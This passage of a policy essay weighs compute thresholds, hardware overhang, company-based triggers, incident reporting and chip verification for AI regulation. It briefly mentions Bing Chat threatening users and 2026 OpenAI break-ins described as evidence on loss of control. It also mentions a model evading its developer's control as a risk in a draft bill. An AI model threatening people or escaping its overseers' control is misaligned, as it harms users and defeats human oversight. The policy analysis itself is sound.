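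Each advance in AI may also carry its own risk. Suppose that reaching safety takes ten major advances, and that each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe at the slower speed. If the advances are equally risky at any speed, going faster still helps, because it reduces the years of exposure without changing the risk from the advances. But going faster may make each advance riskier.

| Path to safety | Risk from years of exposure | Risk from the ten steps | Total risk |
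|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years, 0.5% per step | 9.5% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 50 years, 0.5% per step | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 50 years, 1% per step | 4.9% | 9.6% | 14.0% |
| 50 years, 1.5% per step | 4.9% | 14.0% | 18.2% |

(The total is slightly less than the sum because a catastrophe can happen only once.) With these numbers, going twice as fast stops being worthwhile once it doubles the risk of each step. If it more than doubles that risk, the faster path is more dangerous.

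People who fear loss of control mostly worry about the steps, which they think are riskier when rushed. On this model, if other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a year's delay adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk from them. If the extra year reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, delay makes the world safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Speeding up makes people both richer and safer until growth reaches that rate, beyond which there is a trade-off between wealth and safety. We can't tell from the model alone whether AI development is above or below that rate. The paper's 2024 abstract also concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, meaning one that speeds up technology across the board, rather than a burst of progress in AI capabilities with no matching progress in safety.

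The most serious objection to applying the model is that it assumes a planner decides how much to spend on safety. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the original paper, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If AI companies and governments are racing, more wealth may only speed up the race. Another participant asks why many of the paper's graphs cover hundreds of years, when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. Getting richer over centuries won't help much with a danger that arrives in ten years, though this doesn't refute the model.

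### The overhang argument

A common worry about pausing AI is that it would create a *hardware overhang*, a gap between the compute developers are using and the compute they could quickly start using. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains this worry with the example of a ban on all progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train with far more compute as soon as it ended, and capabilities would rise sharply.

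Suppose the compute a developer can afford for its largest training run triples every year. Without a ban, banks, schools and regulators get a year to adjust to each threefold increase. After a five-year ban, the next run could use 243 (3^5) times as much compute as the last. Better algorithms discovered during the ban would make the jump larger. Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* (2026), an opinion column, makes the related argument that American labs should keep working so that people can understand capabilities that are coming anyway.

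To conclude that a restriction makes the world more dangerous, one has to assume quite a lot:

1. Compute is what holds AI back.
2. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the restriction is in force.
3. The restriction ends suddenly.
4. Developers then catch up with where they would have been.
5. The sudden jump does more harm than the delay prevented.

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. This is some evidence against the argument, but AI may be unusual. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggested that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI is limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The size of an overhang would also depend on the rule. A limit on training runs leaves companies free to buy chips for running existing models.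 The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would lead to a smaller overhang, because it would monitor chips and ban some research on algorithms.

The effect of lifting a ban is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Developers might catch up to the path they would have followed without a pause, or they might continue at their old rate from where they stopped. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two. A regulator could also lift the limit gradually. In the example above, it could let training compute grow ninefold each year instead of threefold, so that developers would catch up over five years without ever making the 243-fold jump. That only works if governments keep the rule in place long enough to phase it out, and there is a real political risk that they won't.

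Even if AI capabilities catch up completely after a pause, that doesn't show the pause is harmful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes pausing harmful from the claim that it makes pausing less helpful than it seems. In the example of the five-year ban, AI is weaker during the ban than it would have been without one, and at most equally capable afterwards. The ban is harmful overall only if the harm from the sudden jump in capability outweighs the benefits of five years of weaker AI and of whatever people did with the time.

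A better version of the argument depends on when researchers get the extra time. Suppose a pause now gives them an extra year with today's models, but faster progress later takes away six months just before dangerous systems arrive. Time in that later period may be more useful, because the models are more like the dangerous ones and people take the problem more seriously. If it is twice as useful, the pause gains nothing, and if it is three times as useful, the pause does harm. A commenter on the same 2023 essay adds that pausing large models might push researchers towards designs that are harder to align.

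Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, reject the hardware overhang argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment requires work that has to happen in sequence and takes time however many people join in. If so, extra years are valuable even when the models are weak. They also point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That was inconsistent, since more hardware leaves room for a bigger jump in capability, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

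Altman has since changed his position and, according to the Hindustan Times column, agreed with Amodei's call for pacing the frontier, though the columnist thinks the companies were already doing it. Even in 2023, one view among the argument's defenders in alignment research was that faster progress had probably helped until around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and had probably done net harm since. This view makes sense if the purpose of moving quickly was to save time for later, when it would be worth more. Amodei claims that today's models are finally informative enough to study. If he's right, that later period has largely arrived, and the best version of the overhang argument is weaker now than it was in 2023.

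### What follows for compute rules

People who accept these arguments think a limit on compute would do harm without reducing risk. It would delay medicines and other benefits, and keep better tools from the people who defend computer systems and screen for biological weapons. Risk would not fall, because attackers would find other tools, existing dangers would last longer, or the capabilities would arrive later all at once.

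These reasons don't fully support one another. The overhang argument holds only if a sudden rise in capability is dangerous and compute limits actually hold capability back. Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of capability development matters much less than how people deploy AI, so someone who agrees with them has little reason to fear a sudden rise. The growth model supports faster progress only up to the point where going faster makes the steps too risky. None of these arguments shows that every limit on compute fails to reduce risk.

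These are also arguments against holding capability back. A compute threshold doesn't hold capability back by itself, so it creates no overhang and takes no tools away from defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and mandatory reporting of incidents. They could object that training compute is a poor way to choose which developers have to report, but that objection would apply even if capability gains did add to net risk.

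## The view that compute is the wrong thing to regulate

Someone can be as worried about AI as the people who want to cap compute and still expect a cap to fail. A system is dangerous because of what it can do, and the amount of compute used to train it is a poor predictor of that. If compute also becomes a worse predictor every year, a rule based on it will burden some developers of harmless models and miss some dangerous models.

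### Two objections from 2024

The most detailed case against compute thresholds is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the best score from a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker credits cleaner data and better techniques, such as distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

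These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameter counts rather than training compute. By the rule of thumb in the first section, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes the same compute to train if it is trained on ten times as many tokens. Some of the small models' success may therefore come from longer training, which would count toward a compute threshold.

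Hooker's criticism of the specific thresholds is harder to answer. She found that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a larger or smaller number. President Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute, yet Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

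She would still have governments treat some models differently from others. She suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain top percentage of each year's models, and an index of risk that combines compute with other measures. The AI company Cohere, whose research lab she led, makes similar recommendations to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute costs money. He contrasts this with American banking law, which puts stricter rules on banks with more capital. Banks generally want to grow despite those rules, whereas an AI company would happily get the same model from half the compute.

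Ball thinks this leaves governments with two bad options. They can keep raising the threshold to cover only the largest companies, but smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or they can leave it unchanged, and it will eventually cover much of the industry. He would still accept reporting requirements for the largest amounts of compute.

He also argued that a rule covering only the largest companies would add little, because those companies already took safety seriously and tested their models extensively. The OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 make that argument hard to rely on.

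Ball is right that developers want to pay less for a given capability, but companies at the frontier usually want more capability. If training becomes three times as efficient, a company can build last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to build a model that would have needed three times as much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months. The compute used for the largest models was doubling even faster, every seven months.

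Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied to the critics that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, even though small models sometimes beat larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a likely exception in 2025. It was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI development, estimated that it likely took less compute to train. If Epoch is right, a threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. A threshold below both would have covered both, and one pair of models can't show that frontier developers no longer need more training compute.

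### How compute becomes capability

A developer buys or rents chips and uses them to adjust a model's parameters until the model predicts text well. Such a model can usually also write programs, answer questions and plan. Someone then runs it, often with software that lets it act on its plans. A training-compute threshold counts only the operations used to adjust the parameters.

Scaling laws describe only how the quality of the predictions depends on the number of those operations. They are power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the avoidable error. But a regulator wants to know whether a model can, for example, break into a bank's computers, and Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting such specific abilities from scale.

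Algorithmic efficiency changes how much capability each operation buys. Researchers sometimes account for this with *effective compute*, the amount of compute that an older method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

CNAS thought that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, frontier models could be trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Better algorithms could make that compute another 1,000 times as effective, for a millionfold increase in "effective compute". Heim and Koessler call effective compute a highly promising measure for regulators. It would be harder to administer than a measure of training compute alone, because a company can count its operations from its own records but has to estimate its efficiency gains, and the methods behind those gains may be trade secrets.

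Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute after training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, which does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. The same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

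In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call improvements of this kind "non-model gains" because they don't require a better underlying model. They point to a version of the small model Qwen3-4B that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini thanks to a new way of using inference compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 also beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra inference compute can replace training only up to a point, but these gains narrow the gap between frontier models and the ones just behind them.

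Tools can give a model further abilities. Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system, gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first system of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group misused Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code by building a complex system around it. Designing such a system takes skill, but others can easily copy a known design.

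Specialised data can have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which it improved performance by as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would. A government could combine an ordinary model with classified information about software flaws or pathogens, and the developer could not test the result beforehand.

Finally, developers can fit more capability into smaller models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given average score on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Reusing an existing model also saves compute and can keep a developer's new model below a threshold, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

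All these methods still start from a trained model. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They also suggest that complex tools may help a capable model more than a weak one. If so, training compute is still a decent guide to where a new ability will first appear, but a much worse guide to who will have it a year later, because people with weaker models can add inference compute and tools.

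### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, which is California's threshold. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then the number of years until it has fallen tenfold is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

A developer could then get the same ability from 10^25 FLOP and stay well below the threshold. The wait depends heavily on the rate:

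| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

At any of these rates, the model would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold within three years. At six times a year or faster, it would also fall below the 10^24 cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

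The slowest rate has the most support. CNAS's doubling time of eight to nine months equals 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, close to the rate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 2.2 to 2.5 years. But the CNAS estimate dates from March 2024, before o1, and even a good average can mislead if progress comes in bursts.

The rates of six and sixteen are best read as hypothetical figures that show how quickly a threshold would become outdated if the usual estimate were too low. There is some reason to think it might be, since Hooker cites an estimate that various techniques applied after training bring gains of 5 to 20 times. But these are one-off gains and can't simply be converted into a yearly rate.

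Puri's tenfold fall in a year is in the size of models, not the compute used to train them, so it isn't direct evidence of a faster rate. Training compute also fell tenfold if developers trained the smaller models on the same amount of text, but only 3.3-fold, close to the slow estimate, if they used three times as much. He also warns that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the benchmarks, in which case some of the improvement isn't real.

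How much this ageing matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks a fixed level of danger, it should come down as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should go up, because developers keep using more compute and more models cross any fixed line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a small staff could hardly examine them all closely.

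No single number can both keep up with the frontier and keep covering older models that are no safer than before. Hooker's adjustable threshold would keep up, but it would drop some of those older models. A model in the top 10% this year might not be next year, though it would be just as useful to a criminal. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly recommend that lawmakers make it possible to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. A number that follows the frontier may be good enough for those who want compute only as a first filter.

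### Wider access and larger leads

Falling costs don't necessarily mean that small developers will catch up with large ones. Heim and Pilz explain why in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Their article summarises a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, which distinguishes two effects of cheaper training.

The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys better performance over time. The companies that spend the most also benefit from this, and they use it to develop models more capable than any before.

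If a large company trains with 10^26 FLOP, a start-up trains with 10^24, and efficiency triples each year, the start-up needs about 4.2 years to match the company's current model. But if the company still uses 10^26 FLOP by then, its new model will be as good as one that would take 10^28 FLOP today, so it will still have 100 times as much effective compute as the start-up. If the company has also bought more chips, that lead will have grown.

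The example assumes, as Heim and Pilz do in their basic model, that both developers learn of every improvement at the same time. Companies that keep their methods secret could get further ahead. But a lead matters little once performance on a task nears its ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a much better model can hardly improve on them. If a weaker model is good enough for some kind of attack, someone else's stronger model reduces the danger only if defenders can use it to stop the attack.

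So overseeing the largest spenders can give good early warning of a capability, even though it can't contain the capability for long. Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wider spread a "critical period", which companies and governments should use to prepare defences. They warn that defence may remain difficult in fields such as biotechnology, even with better models.

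The critical period may be very short. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. People can download these models instead of training their own, so the start-up in the example wouldn't have to wait 4.2 years.

That lag is a serious problem for containing dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. A compute threshold also covers open-weight models if their developers use enough compute, though some don't. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute that would trigger the EU's duties. The lag is also a general figure, and a particular dangerous ability could spread faster or more slowly. How foreign developers would respond to a domestic rule is a separate problem.

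### Training compute and chips

Hooker and Ball mostly criticise thresholds on training compute, and their arguments apply only partly to controls on chips. The shift from training to inference makes training compute a worse measure of capability, but computing power remains valuable because running a model that thinks for longer takes more chips. A government that controlled chips could still affect how many copies of a model someone runs and how long each copy thinks.

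Regulating compute helps against harms that need a lot of it, such as Puri's examples of mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. But he also used historical cases to estimate the compute needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes. He broke each campaign into tasks, such as writing posts or generating images, and measured the tasks on an Nvidia V100, an older chip. Ten V100s, which cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, could handle even his highest estimates. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, which he admits isn't fully proven.

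A compute limit low enough to stop such campaigns would also block the ordinary business and academic uses that Puri examined, all of which took more compute than the campaigns. The compute for a single biomedical experiment is enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

Chip restrictions also delay developers for only a limited time. CNAS calculated that developers restricted to older chips could face roughly ten times the training costs by 2027 if the controls were as effective as possible. But if better algorithms kept spreading freely, those developers would still be only two or three years behind the frontier. How much that delay is worth depends on what others do in that time.

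Governments could instead ask cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check who their customers are or look for suspicious use. Goemans and colleagues consider this potentially useful but expect legal, commercial and privacy obstacles. Such checks would also bring back the problem of thresholds. As Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, SB 1047 would have avoided checking every customer by requiring checks only on those who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. His earlier essay also describes research on spreading a training run across several locations, which could let universities, for example, pool their computers. If that becomes practical, each data centre might handle only a small part of a large run.

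### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Their proposed law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give financial regulation as a precedent. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if something fails elsewhere in the bank. They can sensibly approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks. Poor security could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Neither danger depends on how much compute went into a particular model.

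A law that covers the whole company also avoids some awkward questions about how to measure compute. If a company uses one model to write training data for another, the compute used to write the data may or may not count towards the new model. It's also unclear how to count a training run that fails halfway and has to start again, or a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them just below the threshold. A company-wide law doesn't need to settle these questions to decide whether a company has any duties at all. It would also cover small models such as o1-mini, because it covers their developer.

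Compute could still be part of the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could count only spending on compute, or apply to any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP or $100 million worth of compute. The duties would then extend to the company's other activities. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the difficulties of measuring compute.

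A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. Goemans and colleagues warn that regulating companies could turn into box-ticking, and that licences could protect established companies from competition.

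The spread of dangerous capabilities is a greater difficulty. CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability was falling about 1,000-fold every five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in five years, and its developer would be far below a $1 billion spending trigger. Such a trigger therefore becomes outdated much as a compute threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they "do not have any very good answer" to the problem of dangerous models behind the frontier. They recommend investing heavily in society's defences, and still want to supervise the largest developers because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

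Anthropic would use compute and money together. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, to cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

1. They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. Their annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million, or their yearly budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* earlier suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, so a medium-sized developer could have been covered under that cutoff but exempt under the new one.

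The framework covers only developers that meet both conditions, so compute remains essential to it. A start-up with little money is exempt even if it trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rich company is exempt if none of its models passes 10^25. The second exemption may rarely matter while every leading company trains at least one very large model. A covered company's regular risk reports must include all the models it offers to outsiders, whatever their size. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

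The framework would require covered developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. In October, Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft federal bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report. The government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

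The draft bill is private. The revenue and spending triggers come from the June framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, so the bill could set different ones. The bill would override certain state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the competing bill in the House.

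Under this plan, the government would decide whom to examine partly by the amount of compute used, but a court would need evidence of a model's risk before suspending it. That answers Hooker's complaint that two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks. It also means that the plan depends on evaluators finding the danger in time and a judge finding it imminent enough to act on. A suspension would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, and could do little about one whose weights the developer had already released.

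## The view that compute rules pay even if the added risk is unproven

Most of the objections so far concern rules that try to hold AI back by limiting compute. A government could take more modest steps, such as requiring developers to report their largest training runs or paying engineers to work out how to monitor chips. Either might be worth doing even if nobody has shown that more capable AI adds to net risk.

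The marginal risk of the next model may be small, unknown, or zero as far as today's evidence shows, but in each case it could still turn out to be large. Someone certain that it was zero and would stay zero would have no safety reason to want a compute rule, however light its burden. This view therefore depends on a real possibility of harm, which is much easier to establish than the harm itself.

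### Compute as a filter

A regulator has to choose which models to examine before it knows which ones are dangerous. Test results would be a better guide than compute, but they are available only once a model has been trained, and the number of users is known only after release. Heim and Koessler prefer training compute for this first choice because developers can estimate it before training begins. A cloud company can also check the total without seeing the model's design or training data.

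A compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer might tune a model to get a particular score on a test, but a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Larger training runs also cost more, so a high threshold spares most universities and small companies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and of 10^25 at about $7 million.

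Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of which could seriously help an attacker, and a thorough test costs $1 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If only 30 models exceed a compute threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones, testing those 30 would cost $30 million and miss two dangerous models. Whether the savings justify missing them depends on how much harm they could do, but the threshold catches most of the dangerous models at 3% of the cost. Transformer argues on similar grounds that replacing thresholds with tests of every model would hurt the start-ups that critics of thresholds want to protect.

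The filter's accuracy depends on how well compute predicts risk, which in turn depends on three correlations: compute with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.51 (0.8^3). Heim and Koessler give no such figures, but they call compute a crude proxy because these correlations are imperfect. They also acknowledge that more capable models make fewer mistakes but people rely on them more, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

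They conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. Regulators can use compute to decide who has to notify the government and test their models. They can also use it to require a few precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, but should drop these if they prove unnecessary. They should not use it to decide which safety measures a developer ultimately needs. The EU already regulates large online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its systemic risks, though having that many users doesn't show that it does any harm.

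Koessler and colleagues would base the later decisions mainly on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone acquire a biological weapon. Regulators or companies would set these with the help of risk thresholds, which state the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. For instance, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable for a company to rely on risk thresholds alone when making decisions.

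Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objects that compute thresholds may miss strong models and burden open-source projects. A high threshold would burden few projects. Missing strong models is the more serious problem, and it gets worse as training becomes cheaper. Transformer suggests also covering any model about as capable as those above the threshold, but admits that this is a bit of a fudge. The suggestion is also partly self-defeating, because someone would have to test models below the threshold to find out which ones it covers.

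### Reporting as a way to get evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that lawmakers who wait for evidence may make it harder to get. Companies hold much of that evidence and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, since the documents could help the other side in court. A lack of published evidence of danger is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

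Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. If we don't know whether an ingredient is harmful, that can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label.

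Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of the second kind. Developers would register their most advanced systems, including those they don't plan to release, and document how much compute they use and where it is. They would also commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. Registration could be required above a compute or cost threshold. A company wrongly included would do some unnecessary paperwork, a harm Casper and colleagues consider negligible compared with the risks.

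The value of such information depends on what a government would do with it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model will cause $20 billion in damage, and that the government can prevent this with a restriction costing $4 billion. Imposing the restriction blindly saves $2 billion on average and costs $4 billion, so the government shouldn't do it. But if reports and tests revealed for certain whether the model was dangerous, the government would restrict it only when that was worthwhile, for an expected gain of

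0.1 × ($20 billion − $4 billion) = $1.6 billion

If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models and raised no false alarms, the gain would be $0.8 billion. So good information can be worth a lot even when present evidence doesn't justify a restriction.

The reports can also be useful to people who want more AI. In September 2024, under a Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required developers above a technical threshold to report every quarter on their current training, their plans for the next six months, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The department said it wanted the reports partly to find out whether it needed to stimulate the development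 of models for national defence.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not have required OpenAI to disclose the break-ins of July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the House, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether a model in internal use was involved. This reporting requirement is a good example of what Casper and colleagues have in mind. The break-ins are some of the best evidence available on loss of control, and the public shouldn't have to depend on a company's goodwill to hear about them.

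A registration law would also require staff who can understand what the companies submit, or the government would learn little from it. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the federal government, at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier recommended a staff of 184.

### Building the means to slow down

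Option value is the value of being able to do something later without having to decide now. A government that doesn't know whether it will ever need to slow AI down might still accept some drawbacks to be able to do so.

Suppose a scheme for monitoring compute costs $1 billion. There is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, and a 50% chance that the scheme would avert it. The expected gain is

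0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion

The scheme is worth its price, with $1.5 billion to spare, even though there is a 95% chance that no disaster was coming. It breaks even when the probability of disaster is

cost ÷ (loss × chance that the scheme averts it) = 1 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 2%

These figures are invented, but the formula shows what people would have to disagree about. Someone who puts the danger at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% should both buy the scheme. The result changes quickly if the measure is less effective or more expensive:

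| Measure against a $100 billion disaster | Cost | Chance that it averts the disaster | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring scheme | $1 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Monitoring scheme that rarely works | $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Strict limit on training | $40 billion | 50% | 80% |

The calculation also leaves out the harm that the scheme might do. If the scheme creates a 10% chance that a government slows AI needlessly, at a cost of $20 billion, its expected cost rises by $2 billion. The break-even probability then rises to 6%, so at a 5% risk the scheme is no longer worth its cost.

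Engineers probably couldn't build the scheme quickly once the danger became clear, which is a reason to start before then. The Institute for Progress reports that barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to verify how others use AI chips, and that no method is ready. One idea is to measure a data centre's electricity use, which gives clues about whether it is training a model or running one. Another is to repeat a small sample of another party's computations and check that the results match what it declared. A trusted AI system could also inspect confidential records, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

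If governments wanted an agreement before verification tools were ready, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, which may be the most disruptive ways to slow AI. Better tools would allow narrower limits that leave most uses of AI alone.

It is uncertain how soon anyone will need these tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on AI systems that do AI research. The experts disagreed about how likely such systems were to accelerate progress dramatically, but the workshop report still called for preparation. Preparing despite this disagreement is reasonable if it is cheap and takes years.

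### Proposals with little to regret

A fuller plan comes from Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, which the Institute for Progress published in August. It responds to the employees' letter on pacing. The 23 proposals are supposed to be "low-regret", meaning that the country would have little reason to regret them if the danger never came. They have to meet five criteria:

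1. They aim only at AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They are cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They don't systematically put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse.

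Several of the proposals concern verification. CAISI and the industry would lead a consortium to develop it, with shared hardware for engineers to test their designs and try to break them. In one contest, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The consortium would also coordinate building a data centre where outsiders could verify the work. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres abroad, since checking the declared ones is of little use if a country has hidden others.

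Given these prices, $1 billion seems a sensible figure for the invented scheme. A cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The Institute for Progress also cites an estimate of $277–345 million for a large data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign governments. Five years of CAISI's proposed budget, a $50 million cluster and the data centre at its highest estimate would together cost about $815 million.

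Under other proposals to restrict chips, the United States would stop China from buying more of the equipment used to make them, close gaps in the export controls and keep a register of who owns American AI chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and leads it by about eight months. Tighter controls could raise the ratio to well over 100, but this would add only "several months" to the lead.

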